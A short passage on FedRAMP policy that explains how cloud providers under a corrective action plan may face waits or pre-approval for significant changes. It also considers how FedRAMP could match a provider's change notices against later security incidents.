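However, if a provider is under a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP may make it wait longer before significant changes or submit them for approval in advance. This depends on which provider is making the change, rather than on the type of change. FedRAMP has set no number of failures that would trigger the restriction, and decides the conditions case by case.

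FedRAMP could base those decisions on better evidence than it has had before. Providers must keep a year of notices in a machine-readable format. FedRAMP could match these notices with later security incidents to work out how often each provider's adaptive changes caused one. Routine changes produce no notices, so FedRAMP would have to trace incidents back to the routine changes that caused them.
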